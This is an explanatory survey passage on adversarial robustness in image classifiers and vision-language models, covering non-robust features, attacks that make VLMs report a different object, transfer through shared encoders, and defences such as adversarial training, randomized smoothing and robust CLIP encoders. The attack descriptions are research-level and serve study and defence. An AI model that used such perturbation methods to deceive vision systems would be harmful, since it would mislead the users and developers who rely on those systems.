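The linear account does not explain why networks become sensitive to such faint patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the patterns help predict the label. Training rewards anything that does so, whether or not a person can see it.

They define a feature as a function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to each image. Suppose the average is 0.5 for both ear shape and a faint pattern in the fur. If the adversary can lower it by 0.1 for ear shape and by 2 for the fur pattern, the averages become 0.4 and −1.5. Ear shape is then a robust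 feature, and the fur pattern is useful but *non-robust*.

To test whether real data contains such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on pictures whose labels look wrong:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture, and change the picture slightly until the classifier assigns it to that class.
3. Label the changed picture with the target class, so that what is plainly a dog might have the label "cat".
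4. Train a new network on these pictures, and test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

The experiment used CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the changes typically altered each pixel value by about two steps out of 255. One version of the experiment chose the target class at random, and another gave every class a fixed target, so that all dogs might become "cats".

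| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target result is lower but more striking, because every visible feature in that training set points to the wrong class. A network that relied on those features would call a dog in the test set a "cat". To answer correctly, the network must have learned from the faint changes, and what it learned must also apply to unaltered pictures.

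This would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data should learn many of the same non-robust features. In support of this, Ilyas and colleagues found that, among five architectures, those that learned more from the changed pictures were also more vulnerable to adversarial examples made for the original network.

### Replies to the experiment

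*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments that the journal Distill invited from other researchers, along with the original researchers' answers. Two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each independently rebuilt the relabelling experiment and reproduced the effect, so the disagreement is about how to interpret it.

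In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh examined whether the small changes might add faint traces of visible features. He estimated that such traces could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy with random targets. He found no evidence of this in the fixed-target version, where relying on visible features would lead to wrong answers.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that adversarial examples needn't contain useful features. He searched for changes that fool one network but not ten others trained for the same task. With a budget of 8/255, his changes fooled the original network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his changes, the new network's accuracy on ordinary pictures was 2.5%, so the changes had taught it nothing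 useful about the real classes.

He also built a task with no non-robust features. The images are nearly all black or nearly all white, with some pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple rule could withstand changes of up to 0.9. But when a network was trained until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to overturn its answer on nearly all test images. The same network was robust early in training. Memorising wrong labels can therefore cause adversarial vulnerability by itself.

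Ilyas and colleagues accept these results but say they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples. They also note that Nakkiran's changes don't transfer between models and that models trained on them learn nothing useful, as they would expect if shared features cause transfer. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, they add that some architectures may not learn a useful non-robust feature even if it exists in the data.

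Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks see non-robust features as a special case of relying on superficial correlations. The comparison with shortcuts is helpful, but non-robust features can be harder to detect. A grass background stops predicting cows when the photographs come from a beach. A non-robust feature may keep working on natural photographs from many sources and fail only when somebody manipulates it. If so, ordinary tests on new photographs would never reveal the model's reliance on it.

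*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as another cause. Superposition is the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with one another.

### Replacing what a vision-language model reports

A VLM answers in sentences, so an attack can aim to replace the whole content of a picture. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar tested this in September 2026 on 469 pairs of photographs. They altered the first photograph of each pair so that the visual tokens reaching the language model resembled those of the second, position by position. For example, they altered a picture of a dog to match the tokens of a picture of a cat.

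They then asked the model separate questions about the altered picture and counted a *complete replacement* only if the model answered that the cat was the main object, that there was a cat, and that there was no dog.

| Model and budget | Complete replacement | Confirms the new object |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 2/255 | 6.8% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 4/255 | 33.0% | 79.5% |
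| Qwen3-VL, 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 8/255 | 66.1% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% |

At 4/255, no pixel value changes by more than 1.6% of its range. The newer model was not clearly more or less vulnerable than the older one. With 469 pairs, the 5-point difference at 4/255 could be due to chance, and the order reverses at 8/255.

Many of the failures were partial. At 4/255, Qwen3-VL confirmed the new object in a further 42.4% of pairs but also kept the old one or named the wrong main object. Its descriptions sometimes merged the two photographs, for example by placing the cat from one on the sunlit steps from the other. On short videos, complete replacement reached 35.9% at only 1/255, but the videos came from a different collection, so the comparison with photographs isn't exact.

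The result also shows how much a robustness figure depends on the attack. Zhang and colleagues adapted an earlier attack to the same task, and it never achieved a complete replacement with budgets up to 16/255. A tester who used only that attack would have concluded the model was fully robust by this measure. Another method, which optimised the picture to produce a particular answer, stayed at around 24% from 4/255 upwards. It worked well on the question used during optimisation but often failed when the question changed.

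Zhang and colleagues had full (white-box) access to each model, and the altered pictures did not have to work after compression or rescaling, which many websites apply to uploads. Both models come from the same family. On LLaVA-1.5, an older VLM, the search did not converge within the 500-step limit, so they report no result. A single language model judged all the answers, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.

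Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked only the image encoder, which makes up between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters of the four small open models they tested. At their smallest budget, 0.05 (about 13/255), untargeted attacks changed the meaning of the model's description for 93.0% to 99.8% of the images. Making the model describe a particular unrelated image was much harder, with success rates from 2.0% for Phi-3.5-Vision to 41.2% for Granite-Vision. Here too, a language model decided whether two descriptions had the same meaning.

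Zini and colleagues describe Phi-3.5-Vision as highly robust to targeted attacks. That conclusion is doubtful, because their attack's success rate fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.6%, when they quadrupled the perturbation budget. A success rate that doesn't rise with the budget is one sign of a weak attack. Their attack succeeded 9.2% of the time on a small Qwen2.5-VL model at 13/255, while Zhang and colleagues reached 66.1% on Qwen2.5-VL at only 8/255, with a stricter test of success. The image pairs differed, and the model sizes may have too, but the difference in attacks probably explains much of the gap.

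### Do the changes transfer between vision-language models?

Most users of a closed model can't compute its gradients, so the practical risk depends heavily on transfer. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether their altered pictures fool other models. They report that attacks designed to transfer usually have budgets of 8/255 to 16/255, two to four times the budget of their main result. This suggests that transfer requires larger changes, but the budgets that researchers choose don't show how often smaller changes would fail.

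Other evidence suggests that transfer isn't always poor. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 attack whose title claims over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, all of which OpenAI has since replaced. That figure isn't comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 38.2%. They say researchers usually score targeted attacks by how closely the answer matches the intended description, which doesn't show whether the answer still mentions the original object.

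Changes made to fool one image classifier can also fool others, at rates from almost zero to very high depending on how the attacker makes them. Using a different measure of a change's size and a larger limit on it, Nakkiran found that ordinary PGD changes fooled a newly trained network 82.5% of the time, compared with 1.7% for his own changes. Transfer should be easier between models that share parts. Zini and colleagues note that many VLMs are public, so an attacker could prepare an image on an open model and use it against a system with the same encoder.

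An attacker can also change a vision-language model's answer by putting misleading text on a sign or label in the scene. This requires neither a precise pattern of pixels nor access to the model's weights.

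## How much adversarial robustness do scale and special training buy?

An attacker who knows an ordinary image classifier's weights can usually bring its accuracy to 0% with changes too small to see. The most dependable defence so far is *adversarial training*, which trains the network on images attacked afresh at every step. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ], with every |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ ε

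The average is over training images *x* with labels *y*, and θ is the network's weights. The attacker searches for the change *δ* that raises the loss most (the maximum), and the developer searches for weights that keep even that loss low (the minimum). In practice, the training program attacks each batch of images with projected gradient descent, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and then attacks the next batch using the new weights. A network trained this way gains little from non-robust features, because the attack reverses them.

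The attack makes training expensive. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measure the cost in forward passes, where one forward pass is a single run of an image through the network. An ordinary training step costs about 3: one run forward, and the equivalent of two more to work out how each weight affects the loss. With the usual ten attack steps, it costs about 27:

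- 20 for the attack, because each of its steps needs a run forward and a pass back to the pixels;
- 1 for the output on the unaltered image, which the attack uses as a reference;
- 2 for the outputs on the altered and unaltered images, which the training loss compares;
- 4 to work out the weight changes from both images.

Each training step is therefore about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one.

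### A scaling law for robust networks

The best ordinary networks classify almost 100% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, but in early 2024 the best robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 71%. To test whether more computation would close the gap, Bartoldson and colleagues did more than 230 training runs, using convolutional networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters and sets of 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. The images came from generators of varying quality, measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is 0 for a perfect match.

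They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. With *N* for the number of parameters, *D* for the number of training images and *F* for the FID, it amounts to

loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*(1 + *F*)^v / *D*^β + *E*(1 + *F*)^u

The other letters are constants estimated from the runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third depends only on image quality, so enlarging the network or training set does not reduce it. Language-model researchers use a similar formula without the quality terms. The fitted formula predicted the losses for two generators that were not used to fit it, though a simple version failed on the worst images, those with an FID above 35.

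According to the formula, the network and the training set should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. For 100 times the computation, that means roughly 9 times the parameters and 11 times the images. Earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for the amount of computation they had. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the previous record attempt, which used 267 million parameters and the same amount of training computation. The largest run, on 500 million images, reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images.

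That run took somewhat more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. According to the formula, matching human performance would take about 10³⁰, a billion times as many, even with an unlimited supply of perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Going further would gain little, because the third term keeps robust accuracy from rising much above 90%.

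The 10³⁰ estimate is extrapolated over nine orders of magnitude, so a small error in an exponent could change it enormously. The formula also describes only one family of networks and one training method. A better method would have a different curve, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress requires better algorithms and architectures. The result is much stronger evidence that simply enlarging the 2024 recipe is a poor plan than it is for the estimate itself.

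### Pictures that no longer show a horse

The predicted ceiling of 90% could be an artefact of the formula, or some attacked images might be impossible to classify. To find out, three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. The people labelled about 64% of these correctly on average, and GPT-4 44%. If people also got the other 7,371 images right, as the network did, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

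The team counted an image as valid if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. The commonly quoted figure of about 10% is instead the share of images that people got wrong. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had made the image look to most labellers like the same wrong class that the network chose. In the rest, no class was clearly visible. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

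So a fault in the test explains part of the gap between 74% and 100%, but 17 points remain. The human figures are rough because they come from only three researchers, who knew the study's purpose, and because CIFAR-10 images are so small that people misread some of them even before an attack. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might succeed more often, so the 90% doesn't measure human robustness in the same sense that the 74% measures the network's. The two estimates of 90% may agree partly by luck.

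### The RobustBench leaders

The same network leads the CIFAR-10 table in *RobustBench*'s collection of downloadable models. The collection's code was last updated on 31 March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The late-2020 figure below comes from *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, an earlier edition of the RobustBench leaderboard.

| Test and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
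|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leader in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leader in March 2025 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 with adversarial training (2020) | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Leader in March 2025 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

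The ImageNet leader, MIMIR, is a large vision transformer that learned partly by filling in hidden parts of images. Its lead over the next model is 0.12 points, which is far too small to be meaningful. Scores are lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though the attack budget is half as large. However, ImageNet has 100 times as many classes, and its images have far more pixels for an attacker to change.

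Robustness to attack does not guarantee robustness to other changes to an image. In one example, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network scored 74.4% and three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. But according to *RobustBench*, adversarial training helps on average across all the kinds of damage in that test.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

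The adversarially trained ResNet-50 is 12.5 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary one. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2019) gives a simple example in which such a loss is unavoidable. Each input has one strong feature, which agrees with the label 95% of the time, and thousands of weak features, each of which averages slightly above zero for one label and slightly below zero for the other.

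Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. One of them alone barely predicts the label, but their sum gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift each average to 0.03 in the wrong direction, which makes the sum wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is either 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

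"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" proves that no classifier can avoid a trade-off between standard and robust accuracy when the data has one strong feature and many weak ones. If a classifier's standard accuracy is 1 − *q* and the strong feature is right with probability *p*, its robust accuracy is at most *q* × *p*/(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.95, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. The theorem assumes that the attacker can reverse all the weak features and that they contain information missing from the strong one. It doesn't establish whether this is true of photographs.

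TRADES, the training method that Bartoldson and colleagues used, comes from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). It starts from an identity:

robust error = standard error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attack to succeed. TRADES trains on a matching sum:

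*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + *β* × max over *x*′ of *L*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′))

The first part of the loss rewards right answers on clean images, and the second penalises any difference between the outputs on the clean image *x* and the attacked image *x*′. A larger *β* increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. The paper's proof that the two goals can conflict uses an invented task in which the classes alternate along a line, in strips no wider than the distance the attacker can move an input. A perfect classifier for that task has no robustness, because the attacker can move any input into the other class.

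In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether real image classes are that close together. On a scale from 0 to 1, any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value. The usual attack budget lets each pixel value change by only 8/255, or about 0.031, so attacking two images from different classes can't make them identical. They proved that when classes are separated like this, a classifier exists that is both accurate and robust, and that its output can change smoothly from one class to the other. They therefore attribute the trade-off to training methods, which don't produce functions that are smooth enough and also generalise well.

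Their measurement is a good answer to the example with alternating strips, but it covers a finite set of photographs, and a larger set would contain closer pairs. The measurement is also compatible with the 727 invalid images, because an attacked image of a horse can look like a deer without being close to any photograph of a deer in the collection. At 8/255, a small part of the trade-off may therefore come from requiring models to give labels that no longer fit. The existence of a robust classifier also doesn't tell us how much data or how large a network it takes to find one.

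### The price in data and parameters

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) models two classes as round Gaussian clouds in *d* dimensions. With suitable spacing and noise, a single training example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% standard accuracy. A robust classifier also exists, but learning it takes a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√*d*, whatever the training method. The square root of *d* is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The result shows how robustness could need far more data even when it doesn't reduce accuracy, though it doesn't predict how much data real photographs would require.

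Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a price in parameters. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. For a network with *p* parameters that fits *n* noisy training examples in *d* dimensions, the constant is at least of the order of

√(*n* × *d* / *p*)

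About *n* parameters are enough to fit *n* training examples, but a smooth fit takes about *n* × *d*, where *d* is the number of values in each input. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each, that is about 154 million parameters. The law assumes that the labels contain some randomness, that the network fits them more closely than a perfect predictor could, that its weights aren't enormous, and that the data spreads out roughly like a high-dimensional Gaussian. If images vary in far fewer than 3,072 ways, the number of parameters needed falls accordingly. Having enough parameters doesn't ensure that training finds a smooth function. The law also barely applies to networks that train on each generated image only once, as in Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments, because they don't fit their training data that closely.

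The RobustBench tables suggest that data has mattered a great deal. The following models all have the same architecture, a convolutional network called WideResNet-28-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial, with extra unlabelled images (2019) | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Adversarial, with generated images (2023) | 92.44% | 67.31% |

Both scores rose between 2019 and 2023, which shows that robust training need not lose as much clean accuracy as it did earlier. More and better images may not explain the whole gain, because other parts of the training changed too. Size helped less. A much larger network trained by the 2023 method scored 93.25% on clean images and 70.69% under attack. Combining an ordinary network with a robust one can also reduce the trade-off. MixedNUTS, which does this, scores 81.48% on clean ImageNet images and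 58.50% under attack. Compared with the leading model, its robust accuracy is about a point lower and its clean accuracy nearly three points higher.

### Guarantees from random noise

All these robust accuracies are upper limits that a better attack could lower. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a guarantee against every attack up to a certain size. Their method turns any classifier into a *smoothed* one:

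1. Make many copies of the image and add different random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation *σ*, to each.
2. Run the classifier on all of them and return the most common answer.
3. From the counts, compute a cautious lower estimate *p* of how often the classifier gives that answer under such noise.
4. If *p* is above one half, certify that no change smaller than *R* can alter the smoothed answer. Otherwise, abstain.

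The radius is

*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit. *R* limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, not the largest single change. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, it is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64.

The guarantee works because the noisy copies of an image overlap heavily with those of a slightly altered version, so the classifier must give similar answers on both. Among classifiers with the same *p*, the worst case is one whose boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change. For that classifier, a change of size *r* lowers the probability of the answer from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/*σ*), which stays above one half as long as *r* is less than *R*.

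On ImageNet, a smoothed ResNet-50 was correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the test images. That radius is small for attacks that change every pixel a little, because spreading it evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image lets each value change by only about a third of 1/255. Certifying against every attack that changes each value by up to 4/255 would require a radius of about 6. A larger *σ* allows larger radii, but the classifier has to recognise noisier images.

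The certified answer can also be wrong, since the certificate guarantees only that small changes won't alter it. The certificate doesn't cover rotation, fog or a sticker on a sign, which change pixels by much more than *R*. It applies to the smoothed classifier, and certifying one image can take 100,000 runs. There is also a small chance, set at 0.1% in the original experiments, that sampling error produces a false certificate.

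### Robust encoders for vision-language models

Adversarial training of a whole vision-language model would be extremely expensive, so most researchers harden only the image encoder. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) did this in *Robust CLIP*. Their method, FARE, starts from CLIP's encoder φ₀ and trains a copy φ to minimise

max over *z* of ‖φ(*z*) − φ₀(*x*)‖²

where *z* is any image within the budget around *x*. The new encoder learns to represent an attacked image as the original represented the clean one. This needs no labels, and a developer can put the new encoder into an existing model without retraining the language model.

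Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add captions to this approach in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*. Their method, DAFT, keeps a penalty like FARE's and adds a second one, which pulls the attacked image towards its own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption in the batch. For comparison, they retrained FARE and TeCoA, an earlier method based on class labels, on the same images as DAFT. They tested the encoders on 11 classification datasets, and on captioning and question answering in LLaVA-1.5. The attacks had a budget of 4/255. Captions were scored with CIDEr, which measures how closely their wording matches captions written by people and can exceed 100.

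| Encoder | Classification, clean | Attacked | Captions, clean | Attacked | Questions, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.4% | 0.0% | 102.4 | 3.1 | 55.3% | 0.4% |
| TeCoA | 40.4% | 16.5% | 64.7 | 20.9 | 43.0% | 21.3% |
| FARE | 58.3% | 21.6% | 82.7 | 30.6 | 48.1% | 23.6% |
| DAFT | 57.4% | 23.0% | 80.8 | 32.7 | 47.5% | 24.5% |

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that adversarial fine-tuning on a classification dataset makes the encoder less capable because this training differs too much from CLIP's original training. TeCoA's large loss on clean images fits that argument. DAFT beats FARE by only one or two points. Both lose 18 to 19 points of clean classification accuracy, and under attack both answer only about a quarter of the questions correctly.

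Adversarially training the image encoder from the start helps much more. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) trained LLaVA around encoders that had been trained this way on web-scale images with text. They report averages over two captioning tests and four question-answering tests, with 500 images each. This table uses a strong combination of attacks with a budget of 8/255, twice that of the previous table. The researchers also trained their own version of FARE at a higher image resolution.

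| Encoder and training | Captions, clean | Attacked | Questions, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| CLIP, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Adversarially pretrained encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The pretrained encoder beats FARE on both clean and attacked images, so the earlier methods' heavy loss of clean performance was avoidable. Adversarially training LLaVA itself helped only when its encoder was already robust. With ordinary CLIP, it ruined clean performance and added no robustness. It also worked best when the encoder's weights stayed fixed. Updating them too lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

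Malik and colleagues conclude that training on images with text is the decisive factor, and that scale on images alone is insufficient. Their evidence for the second claim is weak because the image-only encoder they tested was also a smaller network trained on less data (ImageNet). An encoder adversarially trained on web-scale images without text would be a fairer test.

These defences protect only against altered images. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) point out that altered text can also shift CLIP's representations. They combine a robust image encoder with an adversarially fine-tuned text encoder.

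### Does more computation at answer time help?

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that letting its o1 models reason longer before answering made them more resistant to many attacks, most of them in text. The benefit is less certain for images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that it fades when attackers can use gradients or alter images, but that extra reasoning helps considerably more once the image encoder is robust. This is plausible because the language model reasons from the encoder's output. If an attack has turned the visual tokens of a dog into those of a cat, longer reasoning is unlikely to correct the error.

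Other methods use the extra computation on the image. Malik and colleagues added random noise to each image before passing it to LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. This raised the model's scores under attack from almost zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on clean images. The noise moved the features of attacked images back towards those of the clean originals, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. The defence still worked when the attacker accounted for the noise by averaging over many noisy copies, but it failed against a fully adaptive attacker.

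*TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts CLIP's prompts for every image. It makes several altered views of the image and keeps those on which CLIP is most confident. It then tunes learned prompts to make the predictions agree and the internal features resemble statistics recorded in advance. The paper reports 54.1% zero-shot accuracy under AutoAttack with a CLIP model that cuts images into 16-pixel patches, and 49.1% with one that uses 32-pixel patches. However, the attacker alters the image before this adjustment starts, and one who planned for the adjustment might do better. RobustBench accepts only defences that use neither randomness nor an optimisation loop at test time. According to its makers, other defences often hinder gradient-based attacks without substantially improving robustness, unless they have provable guarantees.

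## Has reliability in fact improved more slowly than capability?

Reliability has improved more slowly than capability on some tests and as fast or faster on others, and the same scores can often support either answer. ImageNet-V2, a rebuilt version of the ImageNet test, is a good example. The first three rows below come from Recht and colleagues' study. The last two come from *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces a 7-billion-parameter image encoder trained on images without captions and compares it with its predecessor, DINOv2.

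| Model | Original test | New pictures | Gap (points) | New errors ÷ original errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-152 (2015) | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 1.5 |
| PNASNet (2017) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| DINOv2 (2023) | 87.3% | 79.5% | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| DINOv3 (2025) | 88.4% | 81.4% | 7.0 | 1.6 |

### Which yardstick suits which use

The gap in percentage points has narrowed with every model. It's the right measure for someone who has to plan for extra mistakes, because it is the number of extra mistakes per 100 pictures. DINOv3 makes 7 more per 100 than would be expected from the standard test.

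The ratio of the error rate on new pictures to the published error rate rose until 2017 and has hardly changed since. This matters most to buyers who rely on published error rates, since they should still expect about 60% more errors on new pictures.

Researchers use effective robustness to check whether a new method or dataset did more than raise standard accuracy. A line through AlexNet and PNASNet on the probit scale predicts 77.9% accuracy on the new pictures for DINOv2 and 79.4% for DINOv3. The models score 1.6 and 2.0 points higher than predicted, respectively. The comparison is rough because the DINO models were given larger images and had only a simple classifier fitted to ImageNet.

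A regulator with a minimum score in mind needs to know how many years pass between models reaching it on the original test and reaching it on the new pictures. ResNet-152 reached 78% on the original test in 2015. No network in Recht and colleagues' 2019 study had reached that level on the new pictures, but one from 2022 scored 81.3%, so the delay was between four and seven years. Delays look alarming whenever progress is slow, because a gap of 5 points becomes a delay of ten years if models gain half a point a year.

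### Older and newer models on the same test

The next table compares pairs of models under other kinds of stress. The last two columns give the percentage by which the newer model's error rate is lower.

| Stress and models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under stress | Fall in clean errors | Fall in errors under stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd angles and backgrounds (ObjectNet): DINOv2 (2023), DINOv3 (2025) | 87.3% → 88.4% | 66.4% → 79.0% | 9% | 38% |
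| Heavy visual noise: Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), 3.1 Pro (2026) | 79.1% → 84.2% | 70.3% → 73.6% | 24% | 11% |
| Heavy visual noise: Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), 3.5 Flash (2026) | 75.4% → 78.4% | 63.6% → 62.8% | 12% | −2% |
| Distracting content: GPT-4o (2024), GPT-5 (2025) | 76.7% → 81.6% | 69.2% → 78.1% | 21% | 29% |
| Attacks on CIFAR-10, 8/255: Mądry and colleagues' method (2017), leader in March 2025 | 87.1% → 93.7% | 44.0% → 73.7% | 51% | 53% |
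| Attacks on ImageNet, 4/255: ResNet-50 with adversarial training (2020), leader in March 2025 | 64.0% → 78.6% | 35.0% → 59.7% | 41% | 38% |

Only the Gemini models show a clear lag, and their scores have standard errors of 2 to 3 points. The advantage of GPT-5 over GPT-4o is also uncertain because it is based on 506 images.

The last two rows compare only networks with adversarial training, whose clean and robust error rates fell by about the same proportion. Without adversarial training, robust accuracy is still usually 0% against an attacker who knows the weights, however high the clean accuracy. Qwen3-VL was not clearly harder to attack than Qwen2.5-VL. The best robust accuracy on ImageNet in March 2025 was close to AlexNet's clean accuracy in 2012, more than 12 years earlier.

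For corruptions, *DINOv3* reports an ImageNet-C error score of 19.6, down 19% from DINOv2's 24.1. Comparing these figures with ResNet-50's 76.7% from 2019 is risky because the newer encoders used larger images and were trained differently. Worst-group accuracy is even harder to track over time, because the studies of group DRO and last-layer retraining compare training methods on one kind of network, not successive models, on Waterbirds.

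### Household objects around the world

Accuracy by region is the closest thing to a record of worst-group accuracy over time. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko et al., 2023) compared 98 models, from early convolutional networks to CLIP and DINOv2, on two datasets in which households around the world photographed and labelled their own belongings. DollarStreet has 38,000 pictures from 54 countries, and GeoDE has 61,000 from six regions.

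For each test, they fitted a straight line and calculated how many points models gained for every extra point on ImageNet.

| Test | Points gained per ImageNet point |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.18 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.37 |
| ObjectNet | 1.46 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.50 |
| DollarStreet | 0.53 |

By this measure, accuracy on the four usual shifted tests rose faster than standard accuracy, while accuracy on DollarStreet rose about half as fast. Richards and colleagues had to match DollarStreet's classes to ImageNet's labels, and any poor matches would lower even a perfect model's score, which could account for part of the difference.

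Models improved almost twice as fast on DollarStreet's European pictures as on its African ones. The accuracy gap between the two regions more than tripled from the weakest models to the best, but this is less serious than it sounds because a model that does badly everywhere has little room for a regional gap. ResNets, which were already fairly accurate, averaged a gap of 14.5 points between their best and worst regions, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, the gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points, and the regions improved at similar rates.

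Still, web-scale training had not closed the regional gap by 2023. Retraining only the last layer on more representative images did much better in early experiments by Richards and colleagues, reducing the gap by more than two thirds on both datasets.

### Which kinds of robustness follow capability?

If a robustness score rises whenever models become more capable, improving it may need no separate effort. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether scores on a wide range of safety benchmarks rise with capability. The title is their term for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

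For language models, they proceeded in three steps:

1. Collect each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, and put them on a common scale.
2. Combine them into one capability score by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. For chat models, this sum accounted for about 71% of the variation.
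3. Rank the models by capability and by the safety benchmark, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

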